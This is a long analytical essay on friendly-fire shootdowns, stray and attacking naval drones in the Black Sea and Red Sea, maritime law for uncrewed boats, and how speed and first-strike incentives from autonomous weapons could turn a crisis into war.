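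Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to get ready, not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's record and found a very large potential for false alarms. The batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or about 4,600 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control.

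Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. It had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected the United States to strike back. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a Tor missile launcher had moved it and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were about 105 degrees out. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without permission. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of premeditation. It said the Iranian account left much unexplained, and it blamed senior Iranian officials for keeping the airspace open.

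Less is known about Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which was approaching Grozny on 25 December 2024 while Russian forces were firing at Ukrainian drones. The crew lost satellite navigation, and then something exploded outside. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's preliminary report described holes made by outside objects but did not say who had fired. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded about 10 metres from the aircraft, and mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system. Officials had let the airliner fly into an air battle, but these accounts don't show whether a person or software misidentified it as a drone, or whether the missiles were following a real drone nearby.

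### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the morning after the deaths at Port Shuaiba. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers would have taken "air defences" to mean ground-based missiles, and perhaps an automated system like Patriot.

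A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case instead suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwait. The Congressional Research Service, working from open sources, also attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air Force Times (2026), but warns that its list of losses may change.

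If that is right, the error was mainly human. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to look. Even without a friendly code, the pilot should not fire unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, or whether someone on the ground had told the Kuwaiti pilot that they were hostile. The same mistake probably led to each of the three losses.

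Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that three men whom Iranian television presented as pilots claimed in June to have caused the confusion by attacking a US base in Kuwait in two F-5 fighters. They dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third, so the raid may not explain their loss.

An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March tore through homes and injured 32 people, and the US command said that an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair judged with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the area at the time, and noted the absence of debris from an Iranian drone. Bahrain's government then acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said it had intercepted a drone, according to Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026). Under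 that account, the crew fired at a legitimate target, and shooting it down over houses caused the harm.

### The house in Wyryki-Wola

The Polish case of September 2025 also did not involve misidentification. Three drones had crossed the border near the village of Wyryki, and Poland's operational commander ordered pilots to destroy them before they reached populated areas. TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa* reports prosecutors' findings, published a year later, that a Sidewinder missile from an F-35 hit the roof of a house and its warhead exploded, damaging the property of three families. The prosecutors found no crime, because the commander and pilots had acted within their powers.

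The F-35's pilot was Dutch, and the fighters fired three missiles in the area, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?*. The prosecutors did not say whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. The Polish news site Onet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a technical fault made the missile turn downward almost immediately after launch. If so, no crew could have corrected the error.

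General Roman Polko, a former special-forces commander, told Rzeczpospolita that F-16s, F-35s and their missiles are not made for fighting drones. He also pointed out that a drone left alone might have hit a block of flats in Lublin. According to Kasapoğlu's figures, a Gerbera costs at most $10,000, less than an hour's flying in an F-35. A cheap interceptor with a small warhead might have failed too, but it would have done less damage to the house.

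### Would better automation have prevented them?

Iran Air 655 is the best case for the claim. A program that simply announced "climbing", using data the ship already had, would have contradicted the ship's crew. For flight 752, a launcher that found north by itself, or a screen that showed civilian flights, might have prevented the shootdown. Both changes would have automated a check and left the decision to fire with a person.

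Automating the decision to fire would probably have made the 2003 Patriot shootdowns worse. The software had already misclassified both aircraft, and the two crews had too little time, information or practice to overrule it. A faster system would have fired at the Tornado sooner, and a delay would probably have saved it. Better classification rules would have helped, but the engineers who wrote the original rules did not know they were too broad until the software misclassified the Tornado.

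Software could instead be allowed to block a shot but not to order one. In the example with 1,000 tracks, suppose a program blocks 90 per cent of wrong engagements and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of right ones. The wrong engagements fall from 9.9 to about one, while the right ones barely change. An attacker could exploit such a veto by fitting drones with transponders that imitate airliners. Jamming and spoofing are also a problem, because airliners use satellite signals to work out the positions they broadcast. These signals are disrupted around many of the places that drones attack, so an airliner there may broadcast a false position or none at all. Crews might also check less carefully if they expect the program to catch their mistakes.

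None of this would have protected the house in Wyryki-Wola if the missile was faulty, or helped at Port Shuaiba, where the defences never detected the drone. The simplest way to protect airliners is to close the airspace, which needs no new software. Doing so would have kept flights 752 and 8243 away from the missiles, but each government would have had to cancel flights and admit that it expected an attack.

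### What governments did afterwards

Official first accounts were often wrong, whether through confusion or intent, and corrections took from days to a year.

| Case | First official account | Later account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The aircraft was descending, outside its air corridor | It was climbing, inside the corridor | No open Iranian reprisal; Washington paid the families $61.8 million in 1996 |
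| Patriot losses, 2003 | Patriot fire suspected early | Software misclassified both aircraft | Inquiries; the allies kept fighting together |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Technical fault | Two Iranian missiles, admitted after three days | Protests in Iran, prison sentences, a case at the International Court of Justice |
| Flight 8243, 2024 | Bird strike | Two Russian missiles, admitted after nine months | A long quarrel between Azerbaijan and Russia |
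| Wyryki-Wola, 2025 | A Russian drone | A missile from a Dutch F-35 | A dispute between Poland's president and government |
| F-15Es in Kuwait, 2026 | Kuwaiti air defences | Probably a Kuwaiti fighter | Washington thanked Kuwait for its support |
| Bahrain, 2026 | An Iranian drone hit homes | A Patriot was involved | Both governments still blamed an Iranian attack |

Investigators can take a long time to establish what was fired, even when they have the wreckage. In Poland, early reports in TWZ's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* named the wrong aircraft and the wrong missile. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister in charge of the security services, told TVN24 that everything indicated a missile "fired by our aircraft", Polskie Radio reported. It also reported President Karol Nawrocki's statement that neither he nor his security bureau had received an official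 report. For at least a week, then, the president had no confirmed account of what his own side had fired.

None of these misengagements started a war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after losing its airliner, and some historians think the loss helped persuade its leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. But none of these cases involved two well-armed rivals close to war, which would be the most dangerous situation. Kuwait, Britain and the Netherlands were each allied with the other country involved. Azerbaijan had little prospect of punishing Russia by force, and Ukraine had little prospect of punishing Iran.

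When air defences hit the wrong target, wrongly blaming a rival for the damage may be more dangerous than the mistake itself. In Bahrain, an American missile was probably involved in an explosion that Washington blamed on Iran within hours. The United States and Iran were already at war, so the claim changed little. In a crisis that had not yet turned violent, a government that believed the first account could retaliate against its rival for damage that the government's own air defences had done.

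## Naval drones in the Black Sea and the Red Sea

Attacks at sea are even harder to attribute, because the drone usually destroys itself and the other evidence sinks with the ship. Naval drones have sunk warships and merchant ships in the Black Sea and the Red Sea, which neutral ships use every day, so their record gives some idea of whether uncrewed weapons draw other states into a war.

### How operators steer a distant boat

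Cook (2026) writes in *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says* that naval drones sit so low in the water that they often blend in with other radar signatures. An operator on land steers by watching video from the boat. If the operator's antenna is 30 metres above the water and the boat's is at 1.5 metres, the curve of the Earth blocks a direct radio link beyond about 28 km. Longer-range missions need a relay aircraft or a satellite link. The Ukrainian boat that reached the Romanian port of Constanța in June 2026 had a camera at the stern, a Starlink terminal near the bow and antennas along both sides, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026).

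Software can easily follow a preset route across open water, but to hit a moving ship, an operator or a tracking program has to correct the course. A drone boat at 70 km/h takes 51 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and in that time a freighter at 25 km/h moves about 350 metres. Tracking should be easier than on land, because a ship is large and warm and has only water around it.

Choosing the right ship is hard for an autonomous drone. Its camera may recognise a tanker, but whether the tanker is a target depends on its owner, cargo and destination. Ships broadcast their names and positions by radio, but captains can switch the transmitter off or send false data.

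In September 2022, Ukrainian boats heading for Sevastopol lost contact because Starlink did not cover the waters around Crimea, and Elon Musk, whose company runs the service, refused a request to extend it. Jamming can also cut a boat's link. A boat that loses its link can stop and drift, continue on a programmed course, or blow itself up after a set time. Any of these responses can endanger other ships, since a drifting boat is still armed and a moving one may be far from its planned route when the timer runs out.

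There is little evidence of naval drones choosing their own targets in combat. In October 2025, Ukraine's Security Service presented a boat that it said had AI-assisted targeting to tell friend from foe, but gave no example of software selecting a ship to attack. In September 2026, a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 boat destroyed a Russian naval drone with a heavy machine gun on a remote weapons station, in what Ukraine's navy called the first battle between uncrewed boats. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim (*'First-ever battle'*, 2026). *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the navy claimed a second such victory in November. A gunner at a screen normally operates a remote weapons station, so neither fight is evidence that software decided to fire.

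### From warships to aircraft and tankers

Ukraine's two best-known naval drones are the Magura, operated by military intelligence, and the larger Sea Baby, operated by the Security Service. In July 2023, a Sea Baby attack damaged the Kerch Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia. In February and March 2024, groups of Maguras sank the Russian missile boat *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*. By then Russia had moved much of its fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther east.

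Russia used helicopters and fighters to hunt the boats, so Ukraine armed some Maguras with anti-aircraft missiles. Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Magura shot down a Mi-8 helicopter on 31 December 2024 and that others shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. The missiles home in on heat, so once an operator launches one, it steers itself toward the aircraft. They gave Russian aircrews a reason to fire on any suspicious boat from as far away as possible.

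Attacks on tankers had a greater effect on neutral states. In late November 2025, Ukrainian drone boats hit two Russia-bound tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, near the Turkish coast. tportal's *VIDEO Dronovi kod Turske pogodili tri tankera iz ruske 'flote u sjeni'* cites Ukrainian security sources who identified the boats as Sea Babies. On 10 December, naval drones disabled another tanker, the *Dashan*, which was sailing with its transponders off. Vladimir Putin called such attacks piracy and threatened to cut Ukraine off from the Black Sea, according to Dawn's *Ukraine disables ‘shadow fleet’ vessel with sea drones in Black Sea*.

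It was unclear who carried out some later attacks. In January 2026, a naval drone and an aerial drone reportedly struck the engine room of the tanker *Elbus*, and Newsmax's *Russian-Bound Tanker Hit by Drone in Black Sea* (2026) reported that it was unclear who had sent them. On 28 May, drones attacked three more tankers within about 70 km of the Bosphorus. Two of the drones apparently failed to explode, leaving live explosives beside tankers 20 miles from the strait, according to The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attacks on Three Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tankers in the Black Sea* (2026).

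Ukraine also widened its choice of targets. In July, its boats hit the tankers *Louise 1* and *Banda*. gCaptain's *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea* cites the security firm Ambrey, which said that Ukraine had previously attacked only internationally sanctioned ships, while a tanker matching the *Louise 1* was under Ukrainian sanctions alone. People chose these targets as a matter of policy, which put more neutral owners and crews at risk without any change in the boats' software.

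On 5 June, Ukrainian aerial drones hit five Turkish cargo ships in the Sea of Azov and killed five seafarers. Kyiv said the ships were carrying grain from occupied Ukraine. Turkey had urged calm after the first tanker attacks and repeated its warnings in 2026, but it did not side with Russia. An analyst in Istanbul told Politico that Ankara was anxious to remain a possible mediator, even if that harmed its own interests, according to Digi24's *Războiul hibrid al lui Putin a devenit cinetic*, a Romanian-language account of Politico's report.

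### Russia's boats and the attacks off Romania and Bulgaria

Russia was slower to use naval drones. Its first known success came in August 2025, when a naval drone hit the Ukrainian navy ship *Simferopol* at the mouth of the Danube. Cook cites an Estonian intelligence warning that Russia is forming attack units with these drones in all its fleets.

From early October 2026, drones, both boats and aircraft, repeatedly attacked merchant ships off Romania and Bulgaria. The table gives the best-documented cases, with distances in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). A country's territorial waters end 12 nautical miles from its coast.

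| Date | Ship | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | *HS Dignity* | 15 miles off Bulgaria | Sank |
| 15 October | *Wine Trader* | About 14 miles off Romania | Caught fire, seven of 12 crew missing |
| 23 October | *Khoryv* | 13 miles off Romania | Sank, one dead and three missing |
| 28 October | *Contship Jet* | Between 12 and 24 miles off Bulgaria | Sank, all 18 crew survived |
| 14 November | *Eviapetrol V* and *Marsol* | 4 and 5 miles off Romania | Fires, no casualties |
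| 17 November | *Gas Husky* | On the way to a Romanian port | Holed, all 19 crew survived |

The evidence against Russia is strongest for the *Contship Jet*. A French patrol aircraft photographed naval drones about half an hour before three of them hit the ship, which gave the crew time to leave. A NATO official told Cook that features of the drones' electronics marked them as Russian-made, and that a second intelligence source was certain. Ambrey also thought they resembled a Russian type. But the official did not publish the technical findings, and Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, declined to confirm that Russia was responsible.

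Russia denies using drones against Ukraine's neighbours, but it openly attacks ships that it says supply Ukraine. Its defence ministry claimed two such strikes on 15 November without naming the ships. Many of the ships hit in October were near the Sulina canal, a Romanian waterway that Ukraine uses for exports, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Maritime War Spreads as NATO Faces Growing Security Threat* (2026). Unlike Ukraine, Russia therefore has a motive to attack ships there.

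The November attacks fit this motive less well. The Insider's *Drones attack three commercial vessels off the coast of Romania* used tracking data to show that the *Eviapetrol V*, the *Marsol* and a third ship were all heading for Moldova. An attacker who judged the ships by where they were waiting, without checking their declared destinations, could have mistaken them for ships serving Ukraine. Romania had blamed Russia for the October attacks but did not say who launched the drones that hit these three ships.

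The official said NATO was working on the assumption that Russia targeted merchant ships deliberately but did not necessarily intend to hit them inside members' territorial waters. The three October positions in the table at 13 to 15 miles fit that assumption, though ships also wait there for a berth. Insurance terms may be moving the danger closer to shore. In September, insurers extended their war-risk zone to almost the whole Black Sea but exempted a coastal strip 12 miles wide. Kalin Kalinov, a Bulgarian admiral, told Politico he feared that more ships would therefore sail close to the coast and that the attacks would follow them.

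### The boat in Constanța

In the clearest case of lost control, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 drone boats on the afternoon of 4 June 2026. They were near Sevastopol, about 250 km from Romania, and heading for the eastern Black Sea. *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026) reports that Kyiv suspected Russian electronic warfare. By about six the next morning, one of the boats was in the Romanian port of Constanța, caught in a floating pollution barrier near the headquarters of the sea-rescue agency.

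The boat must have travelled under power, because even if the link had failed at noon, it had only about 18 hours to cover 250 km. That is an average of 14 km/h, and Black Sea currents rarely exceed 4 km/h. The boat had also turned from east to west. The other three boats exploded at sea off Romania, so the four probably shared a cause, such as false satellite signals or the same programmed response to a lost link.

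The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes* (2026) mentions speculation that automated targeting directed the boat toward energy infrastructure, since an oil terminal was a few hundred metres away. That is possible but unlikely, because the boat did not attack the terminal, the other three boats never entered the port, and a navigation failure explains the movements of all four without a targeting program.

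According to Mediafax's *Incidentul din Portul Constanța* (2026), a Romanian coordination centre reported a floating object at 6:20, and Ukraine's navy warned its Romanian counterpart at 9:54. The Ukrainian navy added that without a link it could not cancel the self-destruct command. The boat exploded 33 minutes later, at 10:27, after the authorities had cleared the area, and nobody was hurt. If the boat had been set to explode at 6:30, the warning would have come more than three hours after the explosion.

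Romania asked Ukraine for a permanent communication channel between the two navies and for boats that destroy themselves in safe areas if their operators lose control. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, blamed Russia for the explosion because Russia had started the war. His government's view of the war probably shaped this response more than the cause of the accident did. If a Russian boat had exploded in the same place because of the same fault, a crisis would have been much more likely.

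### The boat beside Neptun Deep

On 20 August, workers at Neptun Deep, a Romanian gas project about 130 to 150 km offshore where several hundred people were working, saw a naval drone a few hundred metres away. The drone was carrying explosives. Romania sent two F-16s with an order to fire. They disabled the drone with cannon fire, and navy divers then destroyed it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Romanian Forces Destroy Russian Drone Near Black Sea Gas Project* (2026).

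Dan blamed Russia. MarineLink's *Romanian Fighter Jets Destroy Marine Drone Near Neptun Deep Project* (2026) reports that his defence minister, Radu Miruță, did not name an owner but said Ukraine had confirmed the boat was not its own. Ukraine had admitted losing its boats in June, which makes its August denial more credible. Since Russia is the only other country known to use armed naval drones in the Black Sea, the boat was probably Russian. The published evidence does not show what it was doing there. A boat with a working link and orders to attack could have reached the pipelaying ship in less than a minute, so it seems more likely that the boat was on surveillance or had lost its link than that Romania stopped an attack just in time.

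The danger may have been greater in the air. UA.News' *Romanian F-16s may have encountered a Russian threat over the Black Sea* relays a later account by Miruță, who had by then left office. He said that Russia had announced temporary flight restrictions in the area after the F-16s took off, and that continuing could have provoked a military response. He also described his worries about the legal position outside territorial waters. A state may warn aircraft of danger over international waters but cannot close that airspace to them. Russia did not respond with force. Miruță made the decision himself, so he has an interest in presenting it as bold.

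### Houthi boats in the Red Sea

The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen's Red Sea coast, used explosive boats before Ukraine did. In January 2017, a remote-controlled boat hit the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* and killed two sailors. The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were supporting Palestinians in Gaza. They relied mainly on missiles and aerial drones, and added explosive boats in January 2024.

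On 12 June 2024, a naval drone struck the stern of the *Tutor*, a Greek-owned bulk carrier, and flooded its engine room, where a sailor died. An airborne weapon then hit the ship, which sank several days later, after the rest of the crew had abandoned it. A small boat can do so much damage because it makes a hole at the waterline, while missiles often hit higher up.

When the Houthis sank two ships in the Red Sea in July 2025, people were close to the targets both times. Gunmen in small craft fired on the *Magic Seas* with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades before explosive boats hit it. All 22 people aboard escaped. The *Eternity C* came under attack the next day and sank on 9 July. Rescuers recovered ten of the 25 people aboard, at least four others were believed dead, and the Houthis took several captive. Nothing published suggests that software selected either ship. The Houthis claimed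 both attacks and released videos of them, so responsibility was not in doubt as it is for the Black Sea attacks.

The United States organised a force to protect shipping in December 2023, and the European Union began escorting ships in February 2024. American and British aircraft bombed Houthi targets, including explosive boats, from January 2024. The United States bombed Yemen again from March 2025 until 6 May, when Oman brokered a truce under which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone. Neither the *Magic Seas* nor the *Eternity C* had a naval escort when the Houthis attacked them two months later. The navies had shot down many missiles and drones, but they had too few ships to escort every merchant ship.

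The Houthis signalled a halt to their Red Sea attacks in November 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza, but threatened to resume if the war there did. By late 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, the main danger to shipping in the Middle East was in the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war* (2026) cites counts of 25 sailors killed there during the year and at least 40 in the Black Sea.

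### A sea with no fence

A drone violates Polish territory as soon as it crosses the border, but a foreign boat can come as close as 12 nautical miles to a country's coast without entering its territory. Farther out, in the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state controls resources such as gas, but foreign navies may sail and exercise there. MarineLink counted nine ships hit in October, only one of them in territorial waters.

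It is also less obvious which country an attack has harmed. The *Contship Jet* had a Greek owner and a Liberian flag and was sailing from Israel to Romania. International law makes the flag state mainly responsible for a ship, but Liberia has no navy that could protect one in the Black Sea. The *Eviapetrol V* case came closest to an attack on NATO, because the ship was flying one member's flag in another's waters.

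Drone wrecks can remain dangerous after their operators have lost them. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have neutralised more than 150 drifting mines since 2022, according to MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026). Aerial drones now drift there too, including two Gerberas that Romanian divers blew up near Neptun Deep nine days before the naval drone appeared. Dumitrescu reports in *Romania calls for NATO support after three commercial vessels hit by drones* that, after the attacks of 14 November, Romania warned ships away from a stretch of coast because of floating objects. A current can carry such an object across the 12-mile line days after anyone last controlled it.

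### Is a boat without a crew a warship?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. An attack boat with nobody aboard seems to fail the last condition. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook accepts a remote crew, but that reading becomes harder to defend once the boat loses its link to the crew.

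Whether a naval drone counts as a warship matters because other states may not board or seize a warship, and because traditionally only warships have had the right to attack enemy shipping. If a drone is instead a weapon, like a torpedo, it needs no crew, but it may also lose the protection of a ship. Other states have already seized American drones at sea. China took an underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In 2022, Iran seized three sailing drones within days of each other, two of them in the Red Sea, and released each within about a day. No one was aboard to be injured or captured, which probably made these disputes easier to settle.

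The law on attacking merchant ships is old and assumes that an attacker can stop a ship, inspect its papers and move its crew to safety. A boat that explodes on contact can do none of this, although its operators could warn the crew by radio first. Lawyers also disagree about whether a neutral tanker becomes a legitimate target by carrying oil that pays for a war. The United States has long taken a broad view of such targets, while most other states require a closer connection to the fighting. Both issues would also arise with a crewed attack boat.

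The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, to which Russia is not a party, may apply by analogy to lost naval drones. A naval drone is not a contact mine, but it creates a similar danger once its engine stops. The convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. The Constanța boat stayed armed for at least 16 hours.

### Do incidents-at-sea rules cover naval drones?

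In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. It required crews to keep clear of each other, give notice of dangerous exercises, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement defines a ship as having a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft as "manned", so its wording does not cover naval or aerial drones.

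The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, is voluntary and relies on radio calls between ships. A drone's remote operators could follow it if they monitored the right channel and had a working link. If the link failed, nobody would answer, and the other captain would not know whether the drone had a fault or was attacking.

The general rules against collisions, also from 1972, apply more broadly, to every craft that can carry people or goods on water, including naval craft. They require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times. A remote operator with cameras and microphones might meet that standard, but only while the link works. The rules can do little about a boat sent to hit a ship on purpose.

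The 1972 naval agreement could be amended by changing a few definitions, and its notices and annual meetings would help with stray boats. But it would not have prevented most of the attacks described here. Its parties were navies at peace that both wanted to avoid accidents, whereas Russia and Ukraine are at war and the Houthis are not a state. Romania has a more limited version, a naval channel with Ukraine, which helped it rule out Ukrainian ownership within hours on 20 August.

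### Which incidents drew in other states?

| Incident | Response of states outside the fight | Part that software played |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker attacks near Turkey, 2025–2026 | Turkey called for calm | No sign that it chose targets |
| Constanța, June 2026 | Romania asked Ukraine for safeguards | Boat probably steered itself after losing its link |
| Neptun Deep, August 2026 | Romania destroyed the boat | Unknown |
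| Attacks off Romania and Bulgaria, autumn 2026 | NATO sent patrol aircraft, radars and drones | No sign that it chose targets |
| Drone attack in Benghazi, Libya, November 2026 | Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar's forces promised reprisals against Ukraine | No sign that it chose targets |
| Red Sea, 2023–2025 | The United States and Britain bombed Yemen | No sign that it chose targets |

Only the Houthi campaign drew outside states into large-scale combat, and they were responding to months of deliberate attacks with many kinds of weapon. A Ukrainian strike on Russian ships in Benghazi killed two Libyan naval officers, according to Digi24. NATO has mostly watched events in the Black Sea. *Romania finally holds Russia responsible for the drone attacks on ships* (Shandra, 2026) reports that Romania has proposed a joint naval command, which the alliance's Black Sea members would take turns leading,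 and is ready to host it from 2028. By early December, neither Romania nor Bulgaria had requested consultations under Article 4, and NATO had not begun escorting merchant ships. Romania's defence minister, Ștefan-Radu Oprea, said that the killing of a NATO citizen "could be" the moment to do so. At least ten Turkish sailors had already died in an attack off Bulgaria in October.

This restraint is some evidence that naval drones are less dangerous to peace than the number of attacks suggests. The NATO official told Cook that Russia and Ukraine had attacked 442 commercial vessels in the Black Sea in 2026, and none of those attacks brought a new state into the war. If each attack carried the same independent risk of doing so, that risk would almost certainly be below 0.7 per cent. But many of the attacks took place far from NATO's coasts. Politico counts at least 13 merchant ships hit since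 October, when the attacks moved close to Romania and Bulgaria. Thirteen attacks without a wider war are too few to be reassuring, because they are compatible with a risk as high as 20 per cent each.

The lack of a crew also does less to calm a crisis at sea than in the air. When Romania destroyed the boat at Neptun Deep, no Russian died and Moscow had nothing it needed to avenge. But the ships that naval drones attack have crews, and a single hit can kill ten people or, in the case of the *Gas Husky*, ignite 3,400 tonnes of liquefied gas.

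So far, autonomy has added to the risk of a crisis mainly through simple functions that kept running after people lost control, especially the engine and self-destruct timer of the boats off Romania. Autonomous target selection would add a new risk, because a boat searching for tankers near Sulina would find ships bound for Ukraine, Moldova and Romania in the same anchorage.

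## How speed and first-strike advantage could turn a crisis into war

The lost boats and misfired missiles of recent years did not start a new war, but few of these incidents involved two well-armed rivals who each thought the other might be about to attack. Most theorists who expect autonomous weapons to make crises more dangerous have that situation in mind. They describe three ways it could turn into war. First, automatic systems on the two sides could react to each other and start fighting without orders. Second, governments could attack because they expect to lose too much by waiting. Third, leaders could use force more readily because no crew is at risk. Only the first requires weapons that can fire without a human decision. Any weapon that does great damage by surprise can create pressure to attack first, and remotely piloted drones already keep their crews out of danger.

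### Automatic systems that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms operating close together during a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to determine whether the other is attacking, because the side that waits may lose its swarm. One side's software might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and open fire. The other side's software would detect a real attack and fire back. Neither army could test this interaction beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

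In a civilian example from April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the prices, found that the first program always slightly undercut the second, at 0.998 times its price, while the second set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, although both programs worked as intended.

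Firing rules could combine in the same way. Suppose one side's systems fire *a* shots for every shot at them and the other side's fire *b*. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1. If both numbers are 2 and each reply takes five seconds, the tenth reply comes 50 seconds after the first shot and contains about 1,000 shots. If one side limits its systems to an average of 0.3 shots for every shot at them while the other stays at 2, the product is 0.6 and the exchange dies out. One side can therefore stop the escalation by limiting its own fire, but its commanders have to accept firing less than the enemy during what may be a real attack.

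Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too fast, as happened in the "flash crash" of May 2010. Paul Scharre's article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018) warns that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. Nobody has authority over two rival armies the way an exchange has authority over its traders. Defense One, an American defence news site, had already called the military equivalent a "flash war" in 2015.

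Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses "damage potential" to mean the damage a faulty weapon could do before someone stops it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between the failure and the correction. If a weapon waits for approval before each attack, its operator has a chance to notice a fault after one wrong target, whereas an unsupervised weapon that attacks a target every minute could hit 60 in an hour. Scharre also expects some failures however well engineers test the weapons, because complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly can fail in more ways than anyone can check. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures "normal accidents".

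Fast automatic fighting could also remove the pauses in which governments negotiate. Suppose one side cuts back its attacks to show that it wants to talk. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. They might also treat a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent attack.

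Today's cheap drones fit this mechanism poorly. A one-way attack drone cannot return fire and can hit only one wrong target, so the danger comes from many drones with the same fault. An automatic gun that shoots down such a drone provokes no automatic reply unless the other side has a system that fires back at the gun. Altmann and Sauer note that some defences can already target the source of incoming fire. Two armies with such defences facing each other across a border, or two groups of naval drones with automatic guns, would come much closer to the scenario. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the chain reaction cannot occur when only one side has autonomous weapons.

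### When it pays to strike first

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, made speed central to the debate in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". In a talk of the same name, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examined how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over choices in battle. He told a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business* that a force fighting at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours has less time to check whether its rival is really attacking and more reason to act before it knows.

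The strength of that reason can be calculated. Let *C* be the cost of a war that a government starts itself, and let *A* be the extra cost of letting the rival strike first. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will attack. If the government strikes, it pays *C* for certain. If it waits, it pays *C* + *A* with probability *p*, and nothing if no attack comes. On average, waiting costs *p*(*C* + *A*), so striking first is cheaper when

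*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *A*)

The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the result.

| Cost of war, *C* | Extra cost of being struck first, *A* | Striking first pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 180 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.40 |

Suppose a government would suffer 90 units of harm in a war it started and 100 in a war that began with a surprise attack on it. It would have to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If a surprise attack would instead raise the harm to 150, it would need to be only 60 per cent sure, even though the war it would start is just as terrible. In this calculation, a weapon is destabilising if it increases the harm from being struck first by a larger proportion than the harm from striking first.

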